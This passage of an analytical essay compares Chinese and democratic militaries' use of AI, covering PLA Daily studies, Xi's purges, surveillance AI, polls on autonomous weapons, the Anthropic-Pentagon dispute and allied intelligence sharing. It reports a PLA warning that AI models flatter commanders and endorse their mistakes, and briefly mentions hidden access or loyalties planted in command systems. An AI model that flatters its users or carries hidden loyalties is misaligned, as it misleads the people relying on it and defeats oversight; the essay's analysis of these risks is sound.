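The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, runs China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and publishes the newspaper PLA Daily. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 dealt with AI, command or party control, and Lim used combinations of Chinese keywords to count the themes in them.

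The number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number in which writers gave a human commander the final decision rose faster, from 45 to 153, but that was only about 6 per cent of the 2025 total. These writers usually argued that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They cited the needs of battle as a reason more than 20 times as often as they cited the party's control of the army.

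Admiral Cooper made nearly the same promise about American strikes on Iran. If the PLA keeps its own promise, the rule that an officer must approve each strike limits both sides. But PLA Daily prints only what the military authorises, so Lim's counts measure an official position and not what units do. That position is also loose, because PLA Daily's writers accept that a commander may let machines act alone within set bounds, as long as the commander can step in.

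### Complaints about data and models

Chinese specialists have been fairly frank about the weaknesses of military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on 59 that discuss obstacles. Writers at the PLA or its academies produced 20 of the 59, and defence-industry engineers and civilian academics produced most of the rest. They described models that nobody could explain, that an enemy could fool and that might fail in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers at a naval academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA has no recent combat data, and some writers thought its exercises were not demanding enough to make up for that. Most of the writers believed that the United States was ahead of China.

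In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026) found similar complaints in newer writing. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, though they could read only the abstracts of some. Chinese writers feared that models would invent facts and that commanders would end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the options the software showed them. They also doubted that officers knew enough about AI to question it. The PLA already uses the term "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces or cope with surprises.

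AI models can also flatter their users. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that a PLA Daily article in June 2026 called this a "severe threat". A model that has learned to please people may endorse a commander's mistake and leave out the evidence against it. This is probably more dangerous in an army whose officers are afraid to contradict their superiors, because nobody will correct the model. But American models also flatter people, and American generals can surround themselves with staff who agree with them.

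These complaints do little to weaken the handicap objection. As Bresnick points out, the American military has many of the same worries, and an unreliable model is a problem for any army. Autocracy does not explain the lack of combat data either, since Russia, also an autocracy, has plenty.

One difference between the two studies slightly favours the objection. Most of the writers Bresnick cited feared that military AI would destabilise relations between rivals, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes, but Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or loss of control in the later PLA publications. An army that does not worry about these dangers is unlikely to limit itself because of them. However, Bresnick included more authors from outside the military, and the PLA may now keep such discussions in classified journals.

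### Coup-proofing and Xi's purges

Coup-proofing is a more distinctively autocratic problem. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explained why some autocracies' armies fight well and others badly by looking at the threats their rulers fear. Rulers who mainly fear their own officers promote loyal people ahead of able ones, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage commanders from sharing information. Rulers who mainly fear a foreign enemy do the opposite. Coup-proofing makes it harder for officers to organise a coup, but also harder for them to coordinate tanks, artillery and aircraft. It could also waste much of the speed that AI offers, because a local commander would still have to wait for a distant headquarters to approve a strike.

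One of her cases is Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly for years despite its good equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam let some units train more realistically, promoted more capable officers and gave them more freedom. In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook the peninsula in less than two days. They also used chemical weapons and greatly outnumbered the defenders, so the reforms don't fully explain the victory. Still, once Saddam feared losing the war, he undid much of his coup-proofing within two years, so a democracy cannot count on coup-proofing to keep a rival weak.

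Xi has removed most of his high command. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. By August, Lim writes, five of the six people Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. The sixth had made a career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key military leadership posts had permanent holders. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) also reports purges in the defence industry.

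Xi's motives for the purges are uncertain. The official charges against Zhang and Liu included corruption, undermining Xi's authority and harming the PLA's ability to fight. In *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, Tirk (2026) sorts foreign analysts' explanations into two groups. Some think Xi saw the generals as political threats, which would fit Talmadge's account of coup-proofing. Others think he saw them as obstacles to preparing the army for war, in which case the purges might eventually improve it. Tirk expects the purges to hinder the commission and the regional commands in large, complex operations but do little harm to the units that would fight.

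### What frightened officers report

Lim connects the purges to AI in two ways. First, a leader who trusts neither the loyalty nor the competence of his officers may hope that machines will make up for these shortcomings. Second, this might fail because an officer who has watched superiors disappear may report that a unit is ready when it is not, and software that advises commanders will base its advice on that false report.

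Suppose 60 of an army's 100 battalions are ready for war, and half of the other 40 falsely report that they are. The software counts 80 as ready. If an invasion requires 75, it will recommend going ahead, and an engineer who checks its calculations will find no error.

China's leaders know that officers send in false reports. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". Articles in PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper's writers also often discuss the quality of AI training data, and in technical detail. Yet Lim found no article that connected fear of the purges with bad data for military AI. Chinese officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may know they could never publish it. Either way, they cannot openly discuss how to fix the problem.

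American officers submit false reports too. In 2015 Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College reported that officers routinely certified training their soldiers had not completed, because the army required more training than anyone had time for. But the army's own college published their findings, which gave the army a chance to act on them.

Lim's prediction is plausible, but no one has yet shown a Chinese system giving bad advice for this reason. As Lim acknowledges, it also applies only to software that relies on what people report. A model that detects submarines by sound or finds ships in satellite images uses sensor data rather than reports from people with careers to protect. AI might even expose false reports, for example by comparing a battalion's claims about its training with its use of fuel and ammunition.

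### Signs that China is moving quickly

The PLA is trying to buy AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related products from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to identify the requests, then read a large share of them by hand. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find submarines by sound, spot camouflaged soldiers or work out a satellite's orbit.

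Many of the Chinese requests gave the supplier only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of fast experimentation, and the small budgets also suggest trials. The researchers could not tell whether any of the products worked or whether units adopted them. A prototype built in six months may not become an established system within a year, as Project Maven's slow path into the American budget showed. Many of the requests also excluded firms less than three years old, which would rule out some of the most inventive ones.

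Wang and colleagues found many reports of Chinese units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but only theoretical discussion of using it to speed up strikes or coordinate groups of drones. The PLA may be hiding its progress, or it may have made little by July 2025. The American and Israeli campaign in Iran has since given it a strong reason to hurry. Liu (2026) reported that in April 2026, after the campaign, PLA Daily published a commentary urging the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Chinese military writers are using an American war to argue for speed, just as Hegseth cites China when he argues for faster adoption in the United States.

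Tirk makes a good case that the PLA is preparing to fight foreign enemies. Some analysts think it exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power, and so doubt that it could win a modern war. But China has a separate force for suppressing unrest, the People's Armed Police. A second armed force is a common protection against coups, but it also frees the army to prepare for foreign enemies. Much of what the PLA is doing would not help it suppress protests. It has built copies of Taiwanese government buildings to train in, and it practises loading armoured vehicles onto civilian ferries. Its air force has more than doubled its number of hardened aircraft shelters and keeps a brigade of old fighter jets, converted to fly without pilots, that can reach Taiwan but not much farther. Even so, Tirk does not think the PLA has met its goal of being able to take Taiwan by 2027 if the United States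 intervenes.

### Machines instead of trusted officers

AI could also protect autocrats from disloyal officers, the problem that coup-proofing tries to solve. Nouwens (2025) suggests in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders could turn to AI command systems to get around disloyalty. A ruler whose machines reliably carried out orders would no longer have to choose between loyal generals and capable ones. Democracies would gain less, because most have little reason to fear a military coup. This may be the best argument that military AI will favour autocracies in the long run, and it applies whether or not democracies limit their own use of AI.

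A ruler could also use AI to watch officers instead of replacing them. One request that Probasco and colleagues found was for software to score people's risk to the PLA by the websites they registered on and the apps they installed, although it was unclear from the request whether these people were soldiers. This kind of software might let Xi relax other controls, such as limits on what commanders may decide themselves, without increasing the risk of a coup.

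Somebody still has to build, update and guard the machines. An engineer with hidden access to the command system might not need the accomplices that a general does, much as in Forethought's account of hidden loyalties. A ruler would therefore have fewer people to fear, but each would be far more dangerous. Chinese military researchers worry about such hidden access, though mostly by a foreign enemy. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article on how to make AI politically reliable, and they suggest that the PLA may assume any system it buys will be politically reliable.

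There is also little sign that the PLA has accepted the idea. Since at least 2018, its newspaper has rejected replacing commanders with AI, and Nouwens wrote that Chinese researchers saw AI command as a distant prospect. Xi could still adopt AI command if the technology became good enough.

### How censorship spoils training data

Research on AI and repression inside autocracies has produced conflicting results. Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, argued that repression makes AI less effective as a tool of repression because people who fear punishment stop writing what they think. Software trained on their posts then has few examples of real dissent to learn from and is less able to detect it later. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

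*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The more censorship and repression there had been earlier, the less accurate the model was. Accuracy fell further during political crises, when people suddenly wrote things they had kept to themselves and a government would most want its censorship to work. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government had not censored, helped considerably. Yang reported the same findings in a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

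The Twitter result shows how an autocracy can reduce the problem. Yang himself argued in the Journal of Democracy in October 2023 that autocracies have the advantage in data, because they can collect candid text from free countries while democracies' models absorb text that repression has distorted. But imported posts can only partly fill the gap, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), because Chinese users avoid censors with coded phrases that may not appear on foreign sites.

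A reader commenting on Farrell's article questioned whether the Communist Party needs such accurate software. The party has held power since 1949 with the help of informants and reports from local officials. The experiment also predates today's language models, which learn from text in many languages and may recognise a new complaint from only a few examples.

The main weakness of this research as evidence about the military rivalry is that Yang tested software that censors posts. Flaws in that software do not affect whether a missile can find a ship. They could matter indirectly if they led Chinese leaders to misjudge how their own people would react to a war.

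### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe a second problem, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Software that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and officials must decide how high a score has to be before the police act. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer real opponents but act against more innocent people, which makes those people angry.

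In a hypothetical city of 10 million adults, 1,000 people are organising against the government. With a low threshold, the software might catch 950 of them and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. With a high threshold, it might wrongly flag only 1,000 people but miss 500 organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that Chinese officials alternate between these two errors. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. Anger at such abuses and at the lockdowns contributed to demonstrations in many cities that November. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks, then detained some of the protesters.

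They overstate the case when they argue that real opponents will always be too rare for better AI to solve the problem. In the same city, a model that caught 900 organisers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce only about 100 false alarms. Their other two reasons are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and local officials distort the figures to please their superiors. Both make it hard to train such a model or even measure its accuracy.

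An autocrat may also care less about false alarms than these studies assume. According to police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a surveillance system in southern Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to detention camps. A democracy's courts would not have allowed these detentions, but they did not set off a revolt in Xinjiang. False alarms become dangerous to a ruler mainly when they affect people who can protest together, as China's pandemic rules did.

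Iran shows another limit of surveillance. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI cameras to find women who were not covering their hair, but the cameras did not prevent a much larger uprising in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by having armed men fire on the crowds, which still required people who would obey that order.

### How police contracts pay for innovation

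Martin Beraja, David Yang and two other economists found evidence that AI and autocrats strengthen each other. They collected data on Chinese facial-recognition firms and their government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition where there was more unrest, as Beraja explains in ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. The purchases then reduced later unrest, according to the summary of Yang's talk *AI-tocracy*. To check that the technology was responsible, the economists looked at how weather affected protests. More people protest on fine days, but this effect was weaker where the police had already bought the software.

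The firms also benefited. After winning police contracts, they developed more new software for both government and commercial customers. A contract can bring a firm money and footage from public cameras, and the firm can use the footage to train other products. Beraja and his co-authors call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression easier.

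The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to. Repression distorts data on people's opinions more than it distorts facial recognition data, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at identifying someone the police already know.

The AI-tocracy findings support the objection that limits handicap democracies. A limit on police facial recognition, such as the EU's, deprives firms of the kind of customers and data that help Chinese firms improve. But the benefit comes from large government contracts, and a democracy can offer those for other purposes, such as reading medical scans or inspecting bridges. China's advantage also has not spread to every kind of AI. Probasco and colleagues describe China as a leader in facial recognition that still trails the United States in the most advanced general models.

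### Comparing these obstacles with democratic limits

Nobody has measured China's internal obstacles and America's legal limits on the same scale, so any comparison is a matter of judgement. The comparison also depends on which use of AI is considered.

China appears to have a larger problem in its high command than the United States does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires officials to review certain weapons, but it doesn't leave joint staff posts vacant or give officers a reason to lie about readiness. The United States has also lost senior officers for political reasons. President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 2025, but the Senate confirmed a successor that April. By August 2026, Xi had left most seats on China's Central Military Commission empty for months.

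The comparison is much less favourable to democracies for sensors, drones and missiles. These systems learn mostly from physical data, and a captain or an engineer can use them without needing the trust of anyone in Beijing. The PLA has no publicly known equivalent of the American senior review, so if that review delays a useful weapon, China probably faces no matching delay. Poor data from military exercises and dependence on foreign chips may hold China back here, but neither has much to do with autocracy.

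China has far fewer limits on domestic surveillance than democracies do, but it benefits less from this than popular accounts suggest. Even a perfect system for watching its citizens would do little to help it defeat the American navy, although the firms that build the system may learn things of military value.

The obstacles also differ in how long they last. Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and Lim cites the analyst Joel Wuthnow, who expects the disruption to be temporary. A democracy that kept a disadvantageous limit because its rival was in disarray might not have time to lift it before the rival recovered.

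A rival's military weakness may not prevent war either. Wuthnow thinks the greater danger will come in the late 2020s, when new commanders have better qualifications but less standing to contradict Xi. A leader who gets only good news about his army from his officers, and perhaps from his software, could start a war he would lose. The PLA's problems would then help the countries defending Taiwan to win, but accurate reports might have prevented the attack.

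## Surveys and records on public consent, recruitment and alliances

A democracy that limits its use of AI might gain support that an autocracy lacks. Voters may pay for military AI if they trust how the army uses it, engineers may agree to build it, and allies may share more intelligence. People who favour limits often make this argument when told that limits handicap democracies. Surveys can test whether people prefer a government that limits itself. Finding out whether they then help that government requires evidence of who enlisted, resigned, signed a contract or stopped sharing secrets.

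### Opinions that depend on accuracy

Most people oppose autonomous weapons when a pollster asks about them without context. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of American adults opposed them. In a 2018 poll of 28 countries, 61 per cent were opposed, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). In ten EU countries a year later, 73 per cent wanted their governments to work towards a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such a ban, commissioned both international polls.

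Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was by giving randomly chosen groups different information about the weapons and comparing their answers. Among Americans who heard no arguments, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support was 61 per cent among people told that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). It was 41 per cent among those told that the weapons were for attack and worked no better. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz acknowledged using a convenience sample, which may not represent the whole population.

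In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had told respondents about possible advantages but never about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. She added that half of them stayed strongly opposed even when they assumed the weapons were necessary and effective, a claim that is hard to reconcile with 61 per cent support. But she was right that he had tested only one side of the argument, and Horowitz agreed that bad news about the weapons would probably increase opposition.

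A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how the risk of mistakes affected support for autonomous drones. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force fighting insurgents in Nigeria, whose commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. With no information about accuracy, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of preferring it doubled when people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. They rose another tenfold when the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake. These increases imply that support rose to about 13 per cent and then to about 60 per cent.

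People apparently expect autonomous drones to make more mistakes than piloted ones. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the piloted drone. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no significant effect on their choice. A government that wants public support for an autonomous weapon may therefore gain more from publishing good test results than from announcing who will be held responsible. Public support for a permanent ban may also fade if the weapons become more accurate than people.

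Some opposition would probably remain even if the technology improved. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (*Morally opposed?*, 2026) found that moral conviction was common, although some people's views depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

Attitudes in autocracies are harder to study, but two projects included China. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, though people in China may hesitate to criticise military technology in a survey.

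The other project, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), is the broadest recent survey. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The least popular use everywhere was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). Support was higher in China and Taiwan, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's overall support.

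People accept AI that reads satellite images, plans evacuations or suggests targets, and their doubts are mainly about killing without human control. So these results don't suggest that democratic publics would restrain every military use of AI. If limits do increase public consent, a rule against killing without human control would probably achieve most of the increase, and broad restrictions on military AI would add little.

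### What changes when a rival has the weapon

The handicap objection is about rivals, and Americans are more likely to support military AI when a poll question mentions them. In August 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were already developing it. Gallup found a similar shift in a poll covered by Axios in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (September 2025). *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other countries developed them first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent.

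In both polls the second question may have hinted at the answer, since respondents could see what the pollster had changed. *AI on the Battlefield?* avoids this problem with an experiment on 2,500 Americans. It reports that information about rivals developing such weapons raised support. Information about allies doing so also raised support, so fear may not be the whole explanation. A weapon may seem more acceptable once other countries have it.

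This complicates the claim that limits earn support. If the public stops wanting a one-sided limit when a rival ignores it, the limit will earn the least support when the country needs that support most. But the same shift makes the limit less of a handicap, provided the army has the weapon ready when voters change their minds.

Hearing about rivals did not reduce support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Many Americans seem willing to match a rival's weapons and to accept a limit that binds both countries.

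### Polls during the Anthropic dispute

*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults taken on 25 February 2026, two days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Seventy-nine per cent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, with Democrats and Republicans equally in favour. Fifty-three per cent said companies should be able to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access.

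Seventy-one per cent of the same respondents agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them, and only 21 per cent supported both developing and deploying them. The majority view is close to what Morgan and colleagues recommended at RAND.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours limits, commissioned another Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 75 per cent wanted human judgement over lethal force. The full results (ARI, 2026) show that 66 per cent said yes and 18 per cent said no when asked whether the military should have safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons "with no human oversight". The wording makes "no" an unattractive answer,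 and the question combines two issues on which a respondent might hold different views.

Voters were less united about the company itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth that March. In ITIF's poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who knew of it, 50 per cent thought penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35 per cent thought it necessary for national security. Republicans were more evenly divided, with 44 per cent calling it necessary and 39 per cent overreach.

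None of these polls asked whether people would enlist, pay higher taxes or change their vote because of a limit on AI. The available record on enlistment does not support the reply. The US Army met its target of 61,000 recruits for the 2025 fiscal year about four months early, as Hegseth was loosening rules on the use of force. Higher pay and preparatory courses for weaker applicants probably explain much of that success, and few recruits were probably thinking about AI. Still, if weaker limits were driving people away from the army, the effect was too small to notice.

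### AI workers and defence contracts

Engineers could matter more than voters here, because the Pentagon depends on a small number of people who can build the most advanced models. Their objections, like the public's, depend on the task. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences what work they would oppose doing for their own country. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but fewer objected to surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and fewer still to software for military logistics.

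Catherine Aiken and two colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies and reported in 2020 that most felt neutral or positive about work funded by the Pentagon. They were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. A ban on lethal autonomy might therefore persuade some reluctant engineers to do other military work, but the survey did not test whether a ban would lead anyone to take such a job.

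For AI companies, ethics may be less of an obstacle to working with the Pentagon than its procurement process, and removing limits on AI use would not speed up that process. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. He found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement process, which he ranked among the most significant obstacles.

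Employees have sometimes changed what their own company sells. In 2018 several thousand Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, and Google chose not to renew its contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Eight years after the letter, the US military used Maven to help select targets in Iran. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

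In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk, and Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's military contracts for more than a year. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

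The Anthropic dispute led to more protest. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". The signers are few compared with Google's workforce of more than 180,000, but a few dozen leading researchers could matter to a laboratory far out of proportion to their number.

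More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic in March. The number later rose to nearly 50, according to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). The employees wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They also said that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier, and that punishing Anthropic would discourage researchers from discussing AI's risks and make American AI less competitive.

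Nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials, including former secretaries of the navy and air force, filed their own brief. They argued that a government acting without legal authority weakens a law-abiding military. They expected the supply-chain designation to damage the Pentagon's partnerships with technology companies, which would leave troops without the best equipment. Microsoft warned that every company selling to the Pentagon would now have to plan for the same risk.

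The former officials' view deserves serious consideration because they once had to equip the forces. But their brief is a prediction, and it is more about punishing a supplier than about the two limits on use. Someone could accept the whole brief and still think the Pentagon should buy its AI elsewhere.

The prediction has little measurable support so far. Anthropic's main rivals accepted the Pentagon's terms, and no other major AI developer is known to have stopped selling to the Pentagon because of the designation. Some technologists had already moved closer to the military. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four current and former executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels.

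People who object to military work can join a company that avoids it, and people who want to do it can join a defence firm such as Anduril, which has grown to several thousand employees since 2017. This sorting reduces both the harm that protests do to military supply and the benefit the Pentagon would get from accepting limits. That would not hold if a model had no equal and its builders all refused the same use, but there is no public record of this happening.

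Slower losses would be harder to see. When a researcher never applies for a defence job, there is no resignation to count, and a start-up that decides against a Pentagon contract need not tell anyone. Comparing the numbers of qualified applicants and bidding companies before and after the designation might reveal such an effect, but nobody has published that comparison.

### European courts and American surveillance

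American surveillance has twice led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The first ruling came in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed how much of that data American agencies could reach. In the second, in 2020, the judges held that American surveillance law, including Section 702, allowed collection beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court.

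More than 5,000 companies had relied on the second agreement. Most data kept flowing under standard contracts between companies, but in May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data and ordered it to stop.

In response, President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies in October 2022 to collect communications only where necessary and proportionate, and set up a body to review foreigners' complaints. The European Commission approved a third agreement in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

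This is the clearest case of a limit whose benefits made up for its drawbacks, because the United States accepted restrictions on its spies and got a firmer legal basis for transatlantic trade. But the gain was commercial, since the court's rulings apply to companies that transfer data, and European intelligence services kept working with the NSA even when no agreement was in force. Biden's order also let Section 702 collection continue, so the agencies gave up much less than they would if the law ended.

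The arrangement also shows that foreign partners put little value on a limit unless it looks likely to last. The Commission had cited the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as one of the safeguards. President Trump removed the board's Democratic members in January 2025, which gave critics a new argument against the agreement, although the General Court judged it on the facts as they stood in 2023.

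### Allies that held back intelligence

Two allied governments reportedly restricted intelligence sharing in 2025. That October the heads of the Netherlands' civilian and military intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans. They worried that someone might use their intelligence for political ends or to violate human rights. They also said relations with the CIA and NSA remained good.

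In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun destroying such boats and killing their crews, and British officials reportedly did not want to take part in strikes they considered illegal. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the story false.

If the report is right, Britain withheld valuable intelligence because the United States had dropped a legal limit on killing. Observed behaviour like this is stronger evidence than any opinion poll. But neither the British nor the Dutch decision was about AI. The American strikes continued, which suggests that British intelligence was not essential to them. The Dutch services did not say publicly how much they were withholding, so outsiders can't estimate the loss.

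Allies had other reasons to be wary. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to pressure its government. European intelligence services that feared similar treatment would have had a reason to rely less on Washington, however good American rules on AI and surveillance were.

### Allies that want faster AI

Other allied decisions favoured speed. NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements. In its defence review that June, Britain promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. Both wanted the kind of software Hegseth wanted, but they made these decisions before the strike on the school at Minab.

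European publics might not object to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of it. The connection was weak, but it suggests that a government facing Russia could lose support by seeming unprepared as well as by seeming reckless.

Cooperation has also continued despite serious legal objections. Two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in an American drone strike asked courts in Germany to make the German government act against the use of Ramstein, an American air base there that relays signals to drones. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint. It accepted that Germany might sometimes have a duty to protect people abroad, but found that the conditions for that duty had not been met.

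An ally may need assurance that American forces will follow the law, and may also need its own forces to keep up with them. Suppose an American ship and a European ship defend the same convoy against missiles. If the European crew must approve every shot while the American crew approves firing at a type of threat in advance, the European ship may fire too late to help. Common rules for switching on automatic fire would solve this while still requiring human approval for attacks on buildings or people. The allies would have to agree on those rules beforehand, and each government would have to trust the others to keep them.

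## Talks and verification methods for limits that bind both sides

If both rivals kept the same limit, the handicap objection would be much weaker, because neither would have an advantage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and military AI more broadly since 2023. They have produced several declarations but no treaty, and the strongest military powers have mostly avoided specific promises. Such promises would also be hard to check, because an army can break many limits on AI use just by changing its software.

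### Voluntary declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. During the summit, the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the version finished that November, governments promise to have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems properly, and keep the ability to switch off any that act in unintended ways.

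Close to 60 countries had endorsed the American declaration by the end of 2024, most of them allies or partners of the United States. China, Russia and India had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether the countries that endorsed it comply. Its measures closely resemble what the Pentagon already required of itself, so the United States gave up almost nothing by endorsing it.

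Later summits won less support. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, and neither China nor the United States was among them. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

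The A Coruña principles mainly concern human responsibility, testing and training, and few would have stopped an army from doing anything it wanted to do. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI therefore explains the American refusal better than fear of a military disadvantage does. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

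### The United Nations talks

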